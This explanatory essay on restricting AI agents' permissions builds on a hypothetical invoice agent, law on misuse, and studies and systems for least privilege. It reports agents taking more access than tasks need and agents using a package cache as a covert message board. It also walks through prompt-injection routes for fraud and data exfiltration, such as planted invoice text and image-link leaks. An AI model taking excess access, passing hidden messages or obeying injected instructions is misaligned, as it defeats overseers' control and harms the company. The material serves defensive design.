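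Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, as the third in this line. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices that its customers were infringing copyright. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), music companies argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

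The Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability, or responsibility for helping someone else infringe, requires intent. The copyright owner must show that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. All the justices agreed on the result, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor would have kept other routes to liability open.

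The court had taken a similar view of guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. A federal statute bars most lawsuits over criminals' use of guns, but allows them if a manufacturer knowingly broke the law on gun sales. The court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers helped dealers make illegal sales. It was not enough that the manufacturers knew some dealers made such sales and failed to stop them.

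The same statute still permits lawsuits for negligent entrustment. Under the rule in Section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a supplier may be liable for physical harm if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use the object in an unreasonably risky way because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". The standard example is lending a car to someone who is drunk. The lender can be liable even if they did not want a crash and the car had no defect.

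Negligent entrustment is stricter than the rule in *Cox* because the lender is dealing with one recipient and has reason to know that person's weaknesses. Someone handing over car keys can see whether the driver is drunk, but Sony couldn't tell which buyers would copy films unlawfully.

European law also requires companies to consider misuse they don't intend. Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must assess the dangers of both intended use and such misuse. An agent that checks invoices is unlikely to fall into that class, but the definition fits its situation well, since the attack on it comes through another system, the mailbox.

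The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse, and the effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. This offers a way to think about the invoice agent's tools in combination, but the directive provides no legal remedy in that case because it compensates individuals for injury, property damage and data loss, not a company for money it pays to a thief.

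### Four questions for a permission rule

These laws don't govern how a company sets an agent's permissions, but their tests suggest four questions for deciding what counts as misuse of a tool:

- What is the tool by nature? Weapons law asks what purpose someone made an object for, and the Budapest Convention asks what a program is primarily for.
- Has anyone altered it? An adapted object can count as a weapon even if the original was harmless.
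- What was it requested for? The laws on burglars' tools depend largely on purpose.
- In what circumstances? A carrier's excuse depends on time and place, and section 5.06 of the *Model Penal Code* looks at the circumstances of possession.

The invoice agent's Python tool is a general-purpose programming language, like Perl. It is closer to the carpenter's hammer than to a dagger, so the company has no reason to ban it as a hacking tool. Prosecutors need to know what a tool's supplier believed, and the fact that most people use Python lawfully is useful evidence of that, but it is poor evidence of what a particular script written by this agent might do.

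The company has given Python access to the network and to everything in the clerk's account, though nobody has rebuilt it to cause harm. Ormerod and Laird think that to adapt an object probably means to alter it so that it becomes suitable for causing injury. A court might not count a change of settings as adaptation, but a permission rule should, because settings can change a program's effects more than new code does. The company should therefore assess Python as installed, with its passwords, add-ons and connections.

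The company wanted Python to compare invoice totals with the ledger. That purpose has to come from the company's own description of the job. The model may give a reason when it asks to run a script, but if it has just read a malicious invoice, that reason may have come from the attacker. The House of Lords' ruling on employees supports this approach. The company should define the limits before the agent starts, so nobody has to guess afterwards whether "check the invoices" included reading the payroll folder.

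The circumstances include the time, the data within reach and what the agent has already read. An agent checking an invoice has an obvious reason to run a script that totals figures, but that reason ends once it has mailed the summary. Ormerod and Laird discuss a similar case, in which a man picks up a glass to defend himself in a pub fight. He commits no weapons offence by doing so, but he probably needs a new excuse if he then carries the glass home through two miles of streets. Access that the company grants in case the agent needs it is more like the taxi driver's hose.

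Together, the answers give the company a working definition of misuse. The company should treat a Python script as misuse if the script reads anything beyond the figures for the comparison, contacts another computer, changes a record or runs when the agent has no comparison to make. A script may be misuse even if it does no harm. For example, the company can refuse to let the agent search the clerk's files for an old invoice, even if the agent has good intentions and would find nothing private, because it doesn't need the search to compare totals.

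The same questions explain why an action can be ordinary work for the clerk and misuse for the agent. The clerk may change a supplier's bank details after checking with the supplier, because her job includes keeping the records correct. The company asked the agent only to read, check, draft and summarise, so the agent has no reason to change the bank details, however convincing the invoice is.

### Where the comparison breaks down

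Courts usually judge an act after it has happened, with witnesses and sometimes video. In Kalinga's case, the judges could see on video that he struck within two seconds of taking the crutch. A harness has to allow or block a script before it runs, using only the request and any record it keeps of earlier steps. The company can answer the questions about Python's nature and alterations before the agent starts. The harness can check some circumstances, such as the time and which files the agent has opened. Purpose is the hardest to check, and a rule that depends on it needs either a narrow description of permitted actions or someone to judge the request.

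Criminal courts also look for a guilty mind, which an overeager or deceived agent may not have. Even if a model had bad intentions, the company might not be able to detect them. A permission check doesn't have to establish intent, though it is sensible for a court to require it before sending someone to prison.

Laws on carrying weapons also depend on intention, although they seem closer to permissions because they are meant to prevent harm. In 1954, the Court of Appeal heard the case of a man at a shooting gallery who lost his temper and shot a woman with an air rifle. He clearly had an excuse for holding the rifle until he turned it on her, so he was guilty of an offence for shooting her, but not for having the weapon. The situation is similar when an agent reads a malicious invoice. Nobody intends to use Python for theft when the clerk starts the agent in the morning, and the attacker's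 instruction may arrive only minutes before the script runs. If permissions were decided by checking for bad intentions at the start, the agent would get everything it needs to commit the fraud.

Negligent entrustment fits better because it judges the person who hands over the object by what they had reason to know about the recipient. The company chose this agent, gave it Python and can take Python away. It also has reason to know that agents sometimes follow instructions in what they read. By contrast, the rules in *Sony* and *Cox* suit Python's developers, who distribute it to millions of strangers and can't see what each does with it.

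Entrustment also deals with a weakness in the law on hacking tools. Under section 3A, a supplier who reads the download logs may be worse off than one who doesn't. A lender can't escape responsibility so easily by ignoring a warning. In June, OpenAI's responders found that agents were using the package cache as a message board, which gave the company reason to expect further misuse, whatever the agents intended. Under an entrustment rule, OpenAI would have had to justify letting the test continue from that point. This comparison doesn't establish that OpenAI was legally liable.

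"Reason to know" covers only what follows from information the lender already has, and it doesn't generally oblige anyone to investigate. The AI Act's rules on foreseeable misuse add that duty for providers of high-risk systems, who must look for likely misuse before an accident reveals it, including misuse that arises from other systems. For the invoice company, this means asking what would happen if an attacker took over a supplier's mailbox, even if that hasn't happened so far.

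Neither idea fits AI agents perfectly. Section 390 covers physical harm and assumes the recipient is a person, while the invoice agent causes financial loss and is software the company itself runs. Foreseeability can also justify almost any restriction, because someone can imagine a harmful use for nearly every tool. The security researchers' objection to section 3A applies here too, because a company that removed every tool with a foreseeable misuse would leave its agent unable to read an invoice.

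A wrongful conviction can take away someone's freedom, which is why prosecutors must prove that someone carrying a cricket bat intended harm. But if the company wrongly refuses a Python script, the clerk may have to compare a few totals herself. The company can therefore reverse the burden of proof and treat even an ordinary tool as the law treats a dagger, refusing each use unless the job gives a reason for it.

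## Choosing which tools to grant

A company that refuses any use the job doesn't justify has to base the invoice agent's tool list on the job. It can list each step, find the least powerful tool that completes it, and leave out everything else. The agent needs read access to the mailbox to read invoices and access to the ledger to check them, but it doesn't need to send email or open the payroll folder.

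The list should cover uses as well as tools. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI holds that connecting an agent to a tool doesn't give it permission for everything the tool can do. In its example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

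It would be easier to give the agent every tool it might need and let the model pick the mildest one that works. In 2026, several research teams tested whether models choose that way.

### How often agents take more access than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with low privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six could complete it. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar while another opened the whole workspace, including email and files. Two models and then human reviewers checked that the low-privilege tools were sufficient.

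The agent had up to five turns. When it called a weak tool, the simulation could return a temporary fault such as a connection error. The agent could then retry, switch to another weak tool or a strong one, or stop. Yang and colleagues recorded over-privilege, meaning more access than the task requires, whenever an agent used a strong tool before trying all the weak ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

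Faults made the problem much worse, as broken tools had for OpenAI's agents. GPT-5.2 went straight to a strong tool in five cases, but turned to one in 13 more after trying one weak tool and in 35 after trying two. The test is strict, since a person who had just seen two tools fail might also choose a stronger one, but a limit on access isn't much use if it lapses whenever the network is slow.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same tendency in models using skills. A skill is a set of written instructions for a type of task that describes what the agent may do and which tools it normally uses. Ten models handled 600 requests about email, online shopping and files, choosing each time from 20 skills. The right answer was the least powerful skill that could do the job. In a separate test of 1,543 requests, the models received the full text of a skill and had to choose tools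 that stayed within its limits.

The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill requests and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool requests, mostly by choosing more access than needed. The failure rate for skills depended heavily on wording, ranging from 3.3% to 16.7% when the request made the necessary access clear and from 75.3% to 87.3% when it hinted at a wider scope than the user needed. Larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini in every setting, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

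The tool figures probably overstate the danger. Li and colleagues count any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privilege, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in the set. They also count empty or unreadable answers as failures, and such answers make up about a third of GPT-5.4's failures on tools.

An agent with excess access can also read more than its task requires. A banking agent needs one call to look up a customer's balance, but it may fetch transactions, savings and card details as well. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) measured this with seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families on 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare. It divided the number of tools an agent called by the number that the user's words strictly required. The averages ran from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low average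 doesn't show restraint, because that model also missed the most tools that it did need.

The best predictor of how many unnecessary tools agents called was how vague the request was. Zhang and colleagues wrote each request in a precise, a moderate and a vague version that all needed the same tools. Precise requests led to almost no unnecessary calls, while vague ones led agents to call 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. Offering more tools increased the excess up to about 24 tools, after which it levelled off. Changing how randomly the model picks its words had no measurable effect.

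They explain the pattern with a simple cost model. Suppose a tool has probability θ of being necessary, leaving out a necessary tool costs *c*⁻, and calling an unnecessary one costs *c*⁺. The expected cost of calling it is (1 − θ)*c*⁺ and the expected cost of leaving it out is θ*c*⁻, so calling is cheaper whenever

θ > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺).

If an agent treats omitting a needed tool call as nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, it will call any tool with more than a one in ten chance of being needed, including tools that are very probably useless. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and haven't shown that models calculate anything like it.

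Human reviewers judged 340 of the extra calls and found 11.8% wanted, 17.0% neutral and 71.2% unwanted. The wanted share rose to 15.6% for vague requests, since fetching a little more sometimes answers the user's next question.

All three studies used simulated tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the strongest of their models tested, so the rates may be quite different today. But the variation in the rates is itself a problem, because if the model makes the choice, how much access the invoice agent uses will depend on which model the company runs, how the clerk words the request and whether a server is down.

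### Asking or training the model to use less

Yang and colleagues told models to prefer tools with low privileges and to try others at the same level before moving up. This reduced over-privilege, but less so once tools began to fail. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to justify each planned call from the user's own words, the amount of unnecessary personal data rose by 9%. Telling them to strike out unjustified calls cut it by 36%, and doing both cut it by 43%. However, the combined method also reduced the share of needed tools that the agents called from 94% to 89%. Models asked to justify a call can apparently produce reasons even for unnecessary ones, so a company shouldn't grant a tool merely because the agent can justify using it.

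A prompt that listed exactly the necessary tools worked much better, removing almost all the excess while agents still called 95% of the tools they needed. But Zhang and colleagues could write such a list only because they already knew which tools each task needed. When they added spare tools to the list, the agents used more unnecessary tools, roughly in proportion to the number added. A company can write a nearly exact list for an agent that processes invoices, because the steps are much the same every day, but can hardly do so for a general assistant.

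General safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two small models after they were trained to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This may be because a request to read a calendar, for example, gives a model no reason to refuse.

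Training models to prefer less privileged tools worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models worked examples of choosing between tools. They then used reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for finishing a task with weak tools and the heaviest penalty for using a strong tool without trying a weak one first. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. The test cases were new but designed like the training cases, so the improvement may be smaller in real work. Even at 27%, the company would need something other than the model to enforce the limit.

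### Hiding and blocking tools

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared a written rule with software that enforces it. The study used 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent outside its role, and a catalogue of 507 tools. In one task, an agent that should only analyse data receives a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer and asking for an urgent $5,000 refund. The table shows how often three models chose a forbidden tool.

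| Model | No restriction | Written list of allowed tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a list of tools, the proxy checks a signed token that gives the agent's role and returns only the tools for that role. It checks again when a call arrives, in case the model names a tool it was never shown. This second check makes the limit secure. Hiding tools mainly makes the model less likely to try them and shortens the prompt. Uppala estimates that listing 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) to every request.

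The zeros follow from the design and would hold for any model. The written list might do better in practice than the table suggests, because the main test forced the models to call a tool every time. Uppala also ran 100 requests that no allowed tool could satisfy and let the models decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to call a tool in 99% of cases with either the list or the proxy, while Llama declined in only 13% with the list and 29% with the proxy. A good model may therefore obey a written rule nearly all the time, but a single violation is enough for an attacker to succeed.

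A proxy enforces whatever policy it receives, including a bad one. In Uppala's version, an agent with a payments role sees every payments tool, whether it is drafting a payment or only looking one up. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a finer-grained method called risk-aware causal gating, which changes which tools the agent can see at each step.

One system records the facts each tool needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. The system finds the most efficient chain of tools from the current state to the goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. It hides a risky tool until the required authorisation is among the recorded facts. If that leaves no tools to show, it offers one that can obtain the authorisation, or stops and requests human help. For example, an agent answering an email searches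 for the message, reads it and drafts a reply, and it sees the sending tool only after the recipient is confirmed. The system never shows the sending tool if the task is only to summarise the email.

Each chain's penalty is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, where a low-risk tool scores 0, a medium-risk one 1 and a high-risk one 4. With λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds as much to the penalty as eight extra steps, so the software will choose a much longer chain to avoid it. With λ = 0.5, the software kept choosing dangerous shortcuts that its own gate then blocked, and half the tasks that needed an authorised action failed.

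Iyer and Babu tested the method against 240 prompt injections, replacing the model with a stand-in that followed every injection it could. All the attacks succeeded when every tool was visible, and none did under gating. With a filter that ignored risk and showed whatever tool the next step needed, 25% succeeded. Tests with seven real models gave the same results for both the filter and gating. The 25% figure doesn't indicate how often real attacks would succeed, because Iyer and Babu wrote the benchmark themselves and put a dangerous shortcut in a quarter of the tasks.

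The protection also disappears if an attacker can forge the authorisation. When the injected text could do that, the attack success rate went back to 25%. In the benchmark, reading an email can confirm the recipient using verified details of the message. If those details are only the sender's address, the supplier whose mailbox the thief has taken over would still be confirmed as the recipient.

### Replacing a general tool with a narrow one

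Gating controls when the invoice agent can see its mail tool, but once the tool is visible, the agent can email anyone. It only needs to send a summary to the finance manager, so the company can replace "send email" with a tool called "send a summary to the finance manager". This tool accepts the text of the summary and has no field for a recipient. The address is stored in the tool's settings, where the agent can't change it.

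For now, assume that Python can't reach the network and that the browser isn't signed in to the clerk's webmail. Otherwise the agent could send ordinary mail through either of them, and the new tool would achieve nothing. The inventory listed three dangerous pairs that included sending mail:

| Pair | What the agent can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read email, send email | Forward the clerk's messages to an outsider | Show the manager private messages |
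| Send email, browse the web | Send suppliers a false notice in the clerk's name | Repeat the false notice to the manager |
| Send email, accounting system | Mail the ledger to an outsider | Mail it to the manager |

The company's tools other than Python formed 11 combinations, seven of which included sending mail. Three of the seven now give the agent no direct way to get data out of the company: sending with reading, sending with the accounting system, and all three together. The other four include the browser, which the agent can still use to send data out in a search or a web form. The agent can also no longer mail itself instructions for the next morning, because the summary goes to the manager's mailbox instead of the clerk's.

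The bank-details fraud still works because it doesn't require sending mail. The company can limit access to the accounting system in the same way, with one tool that reads the ledger, another that drafts a payment, and none that edits supplier records. The agent then can't change the account number on file. But if the drafting tool accepts any account number, the agent can still enter the thief's number in the payment.

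Narrow tools take work to build, and each one rules out something the clerk may want later, such as sending the summary to a colleague while the manager is away. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a task that runs every morning, but they are harder to justify for an assistant whose jobs change by the hour.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

A company that can't rebuild every tool can at least avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of capabilities. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into stealing the data. A single tool can supply all three capabilities. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers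 store and share code, could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

The last of the three is easy to overlook. A tool that loads an image from the web can leak data in the image's address, and a link the agent displays can leak data the same way if someone clicks it. The finance manager's summary should therefore contain no links or images.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of vulnerability, and reports that the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is decent evidence that removing one element works. Filters that try to recognise malicious text are a weaker defence. Some vendors claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

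Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally.

The last property in Meta's test is broader than the one in Willison's. The bank-details fraud changes a record but sends no data to anyone, so an agent could pass Willison's test and still pay the thief, but it would fail Meta's test.

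One objection to the rule is that many useful jobs need all three. The invoice agent has to read suppliers' mail, consult the ledger and draft payments. Meta accepts that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as a process that runs in the background with nobody there to approve its actions.

Meta suggests weakening a property instead of removing it, for example by letting a mail agent write only to trusted recipients, as the summary tool does, or read mail only from trusted senders. Restricting senders fails for invoices, because the malicious message comes from a real supplier's account.

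Another option is to split the job so that no session has all three properties. One agent could read the invoices with no access to anything else, and another could check the ledger and draft payments without seeing the mail. The split fails if the first agent passes on free text, because that text can include instructions from an invoice's small print. The harness should therefore accept only fixed fields, such as the invoice number, date and amount. This keeps out instructions but not false facts, such as a thief's account number in the account number field.

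The remaining option is to have a person approve the agent's actions. Meta requires this, or another reliable check, for any agent that needs all three properties in one session, but warns that users may approve without looking. The finance manager at the invoice company already approves payments, but would compare only the amounts and still release the payment to the thief.

Following the rule doesn't make an agent safe in other respects. An agent that never reads a stranger's text can still delete the ledger by mistake. Meta notes that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

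### Grants that add up across agents

When a company splits a job among several agents, each may look harmless on its own. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing one account at a time misses what the agents can do together, and proposes a way to screen for these combined abilities.

The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with departments as branches. Two agents have a link if one can write something that the other reads, or if they can message each other. The weight of a link depends on how far apart in the company their access reaches. For two resources, Parisel calculates this distance as

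*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the data. In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top, so *D* is 1. With *F* at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The company picks a threshold, keeps the links that reach it, and searches them for chains in which one agent's approval unlocks another's access.

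In one chain of agents, a finance agent can write wire transfers and place approvals in a signing queue. An engineering agent reads the queue and can open the file describing a software release that those approvals unlock. Both agents stay within their own limits, but one can authorise what the other does. In another chain, an agent trying to get a release approved writes the evidence that the approving agent reads, so it can influence the decision without having permission to make it.

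Parisel invented these cases and didn't test the method on a real company. A link means only that influence is possible, much like the outer limit on authority that Miller and Shapiro described, so the screening will flag many pairs that never cause trouble. The method also assigns no more distance to deleting a file than to reading it.

The invoice agent could easily end up in a chain like this. Suppose the finance manager also gets an agent, which reads the manager's mail and releases any payment that the summary describes as checked. Although the invoice agent can't release payments and the manager's agent never opens a supplier's invoice, a sentence from the small print could still reach the manager's agent through the summary. To prevent this, the company could limit the summary to fixed fields and let only the manager release payments.

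## Tying each permission to one task: capabilities

Narrower tools limit what the invoice agent can do, but not when or for which invoices. The agent can still draft payments all day, to any supplier and any number of times, although the clerk only wants payments for that morning's invoices. A capability can include these limits. It is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants specified rights to it. Computer scientists have designed systems around capabilities since the 1960s, and the best-known argument for them is the story of a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records.

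### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story" from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics, in a file called (SYSX)STAT, on which features of the programming language people used. To allow this, Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's home directory, SYSX.

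The billing records were in the same directory, in the file (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to change that file, and the compiler had that right only because it had to keep statistics. The compiler held some permissions from the customer and some from Tymshare, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy.

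The obvious repairs all failed. The compiler couldn't reject files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't reject everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. Rejecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose which of its two sets of permissions to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

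A stricter access-control list doesn't solve the problem. If Tymshare let the compiler write to no file in SYSX except the statistics file, the billing records would be safe, but a customer could still name the statistics file as the destination for debugging output and destroy it. The list records that the compiler may write to the file, but not whose request it is carrying out. Miller and colleagues trace this to the way list-based systems separate a file's name from the right to use it. Anyone can pass a name to a program, which then uses its own rights to access the file.

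In a capability system, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability to the statistics file, and the customer gives it a capability to an output file instead of a file name. The customer has no capability to the billing file, so they can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler uses Tymshare's capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, and nobody has to write a rule about directories.

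Ordinary operating systems already work this way in some cases. Miller and Shapiro point out that when a user runs `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, whereas `cp` has to open files by name. `cat` could do this job without access to any other file, although on common systems it still has that access.

Like the compiler's requests, the invoice agent's requests to the accounting system don't show whose wishes it is carrying out.

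### Passing a capability on and taking it back

In the object-capability model, which describes most working capability systems, a program can acquire a capability in only four ways:

- It holds the capability when the system starts.
- It creates something new and receives the only capability to it.
- The program that created it gave it some of its own capabilities.
- Another program sends it one in a message.

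A program can send a capability only if it already holds both that capability and one to the recipient. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no capability links two groups of programs, they can never gain access to each other.

Passing a capability to another program is called delegation. Attenuation means passing on only some of the rights it carries. For example, a program that can read and change a file might pass on only the right to read it. A capability may expire at a set time or after a set number of uses, and revocation withdraws it early.

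Capabilities can be revoked, although many researchers believed they could not, because nobody can reach into a program and remove a capability it holds. Miller and colleagues point to a method that Redell described in 1974. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have temporary access to Carol. She gives him a capability to a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to Carol, and keeps control of the forwarder herself. When she switches it off, Bob still has his capability, but it and any copies he has given to others stop working. The method fails if Carol gives Bob direct access to herself.

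Capabilities for agents are usually tokens made of signed text, which are easier to copy than references that an operating system protects. Miller and colleagues compare such tokens to keys, because the holder can give a copy to anyone. Designers therefore often tie each token to one agent. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker of about 160 lines of Python does this and checks the token on every tool call. Each delegation can add conditions but not remove them. The broker blocked four kinds of attack, including the use of stolen tokens, that all succeeded without it.

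Signed tokens are also harder to revoke. A service that checks only the signature will still accept a token after it has been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent must request a new token. A revoked token may then keep working for a few minutes, and longer if it has passed through a chain of agents. *DelegateGuard* (2026) instead records which token each new token came from, so that revoking a token also disables all those derived from it.

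### Capsicum

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-family operating system. A program opens the files and connections it needs, then enters "capability mode", where it loses its ambient authority and can no longer open a file just by naming it. Neither the program nor any program it starts can leave this mode.

Capsicum builds on file descriptors, the numbers Unix programs use to refer to open files. A descriptor normally allows more than its purpose requires. For example, a program that opened a file only for reading may still be able to change the file's access settings. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 rights the program has. Any capability made from that one can include only rights on that list.

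A capability can also cover a folder. If descriptor 4 stands for `/lib`, the program can use it to open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`, because the two dots lead out of the folder.

Watson and colleagues needed to change only about ten lines of code to confine tcpdump, a network monitor with a history of security flaws, and about 100 to confine the Chromium browser. Confining the compression program gzip added 2.4 milliseconds to each run. Unlike tcpdump, an agent needs different access from one run to the next, so several designs from 2026 create capabilities while the agent is working.

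### Checking a token on every call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) places two pieces of software between an agent and its tools. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it. A gateway then checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

The model must give a purpose for the call, and the engine issues a token only if the policy allows that purpose for that tool. The engine checks six other conditions, including whether the agent has completed any required earlier step and whether the new token would form a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds. The token records the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of permitted calls. The gateway verifies the token's signature, then checks that nobody has revoked it, that it has calls left, and that the agent and request match it.

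In the banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, and the agent must look up the balance first. An agent can delegate a token within its session, but only for the same action and resource and never with more time or calls. The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal call. With the default settings, the agent loses the right to change anything after two such calls and all access after three.

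Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The last column gives the fall in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
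| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and didn't change them during the tests. A company can't read its users' requests in advance, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or failed to mark a source as untrusted. Others only aimed to make the model give a misleading answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

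### Ending access when the step is done

A token that expires after 30 seconds suits a payment, but a coding agent may need a file for several steps of unknown length. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ties access to the step instead of a time limit. In its system, PORTICO, each task has a contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what else it may request, which events end that extra access, and what it may never access.

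In the main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to `api.py` and has to carry the change over to `serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to `api.py` and its tests. It tries to read some notes on packaging, and PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
2. It requests access to `serialization.py`, which the contract allows on request. PORTICO creates temporary handles for reading and editing the file, and the agent sees them on its next turn.
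3. The agent reads and edits the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handles.
5. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO ends or renews access only after a trusted event, such as a person's approval or the result of a test that PORTICO itself ran. Model output claiming that a step is finished does not change access.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed all ten test runs. When the agent tried to reread a file after the step had ended, PORTICO refused all ten times and the other version allowed it all ten times. The refusals follow from the design, so the more useful finding is that withdrawing access did not prevent any task from being completed in these runs.

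In other tests, agents completed fewer tasks with PORTICO. In 185 runs of coding tasks, they completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. About 8% of the runs with the fixed list went outside the contract, and none of the runs with PORTICO did. The causes of failure included grants that were too narrow, contracts that gave the agent no way to request what it needed, and mistakes by the model. In another 42 tests on real software projects, agents succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 with the version that never withdrew access. Some contracts had ended access too early and offered no way to renew it.

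Santos-Grueiro tested the system without the ability to request more access. Limited to their initial access, agents completed about 21% of the coding tasks that needed wider access or similar help, compared with 87% with the full system.

### Letting a model draft the grant

AgentCap and PORTICO both depend on rules that someone wrote in advance. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a system in which a language model drafts a short-lived grant, or lease, for an action. A checker, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, then accepts or rejects the draft.

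Each field in a lease must come from one of four sources. The user's request supplies the goal, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the permitted steps, and the tool's definition determines how to call it. Documents, tool outputs and anything else the agent reads while working can supply only data. The model may leave out something the user authorised or choose a shorter lease, but it can't add anything.

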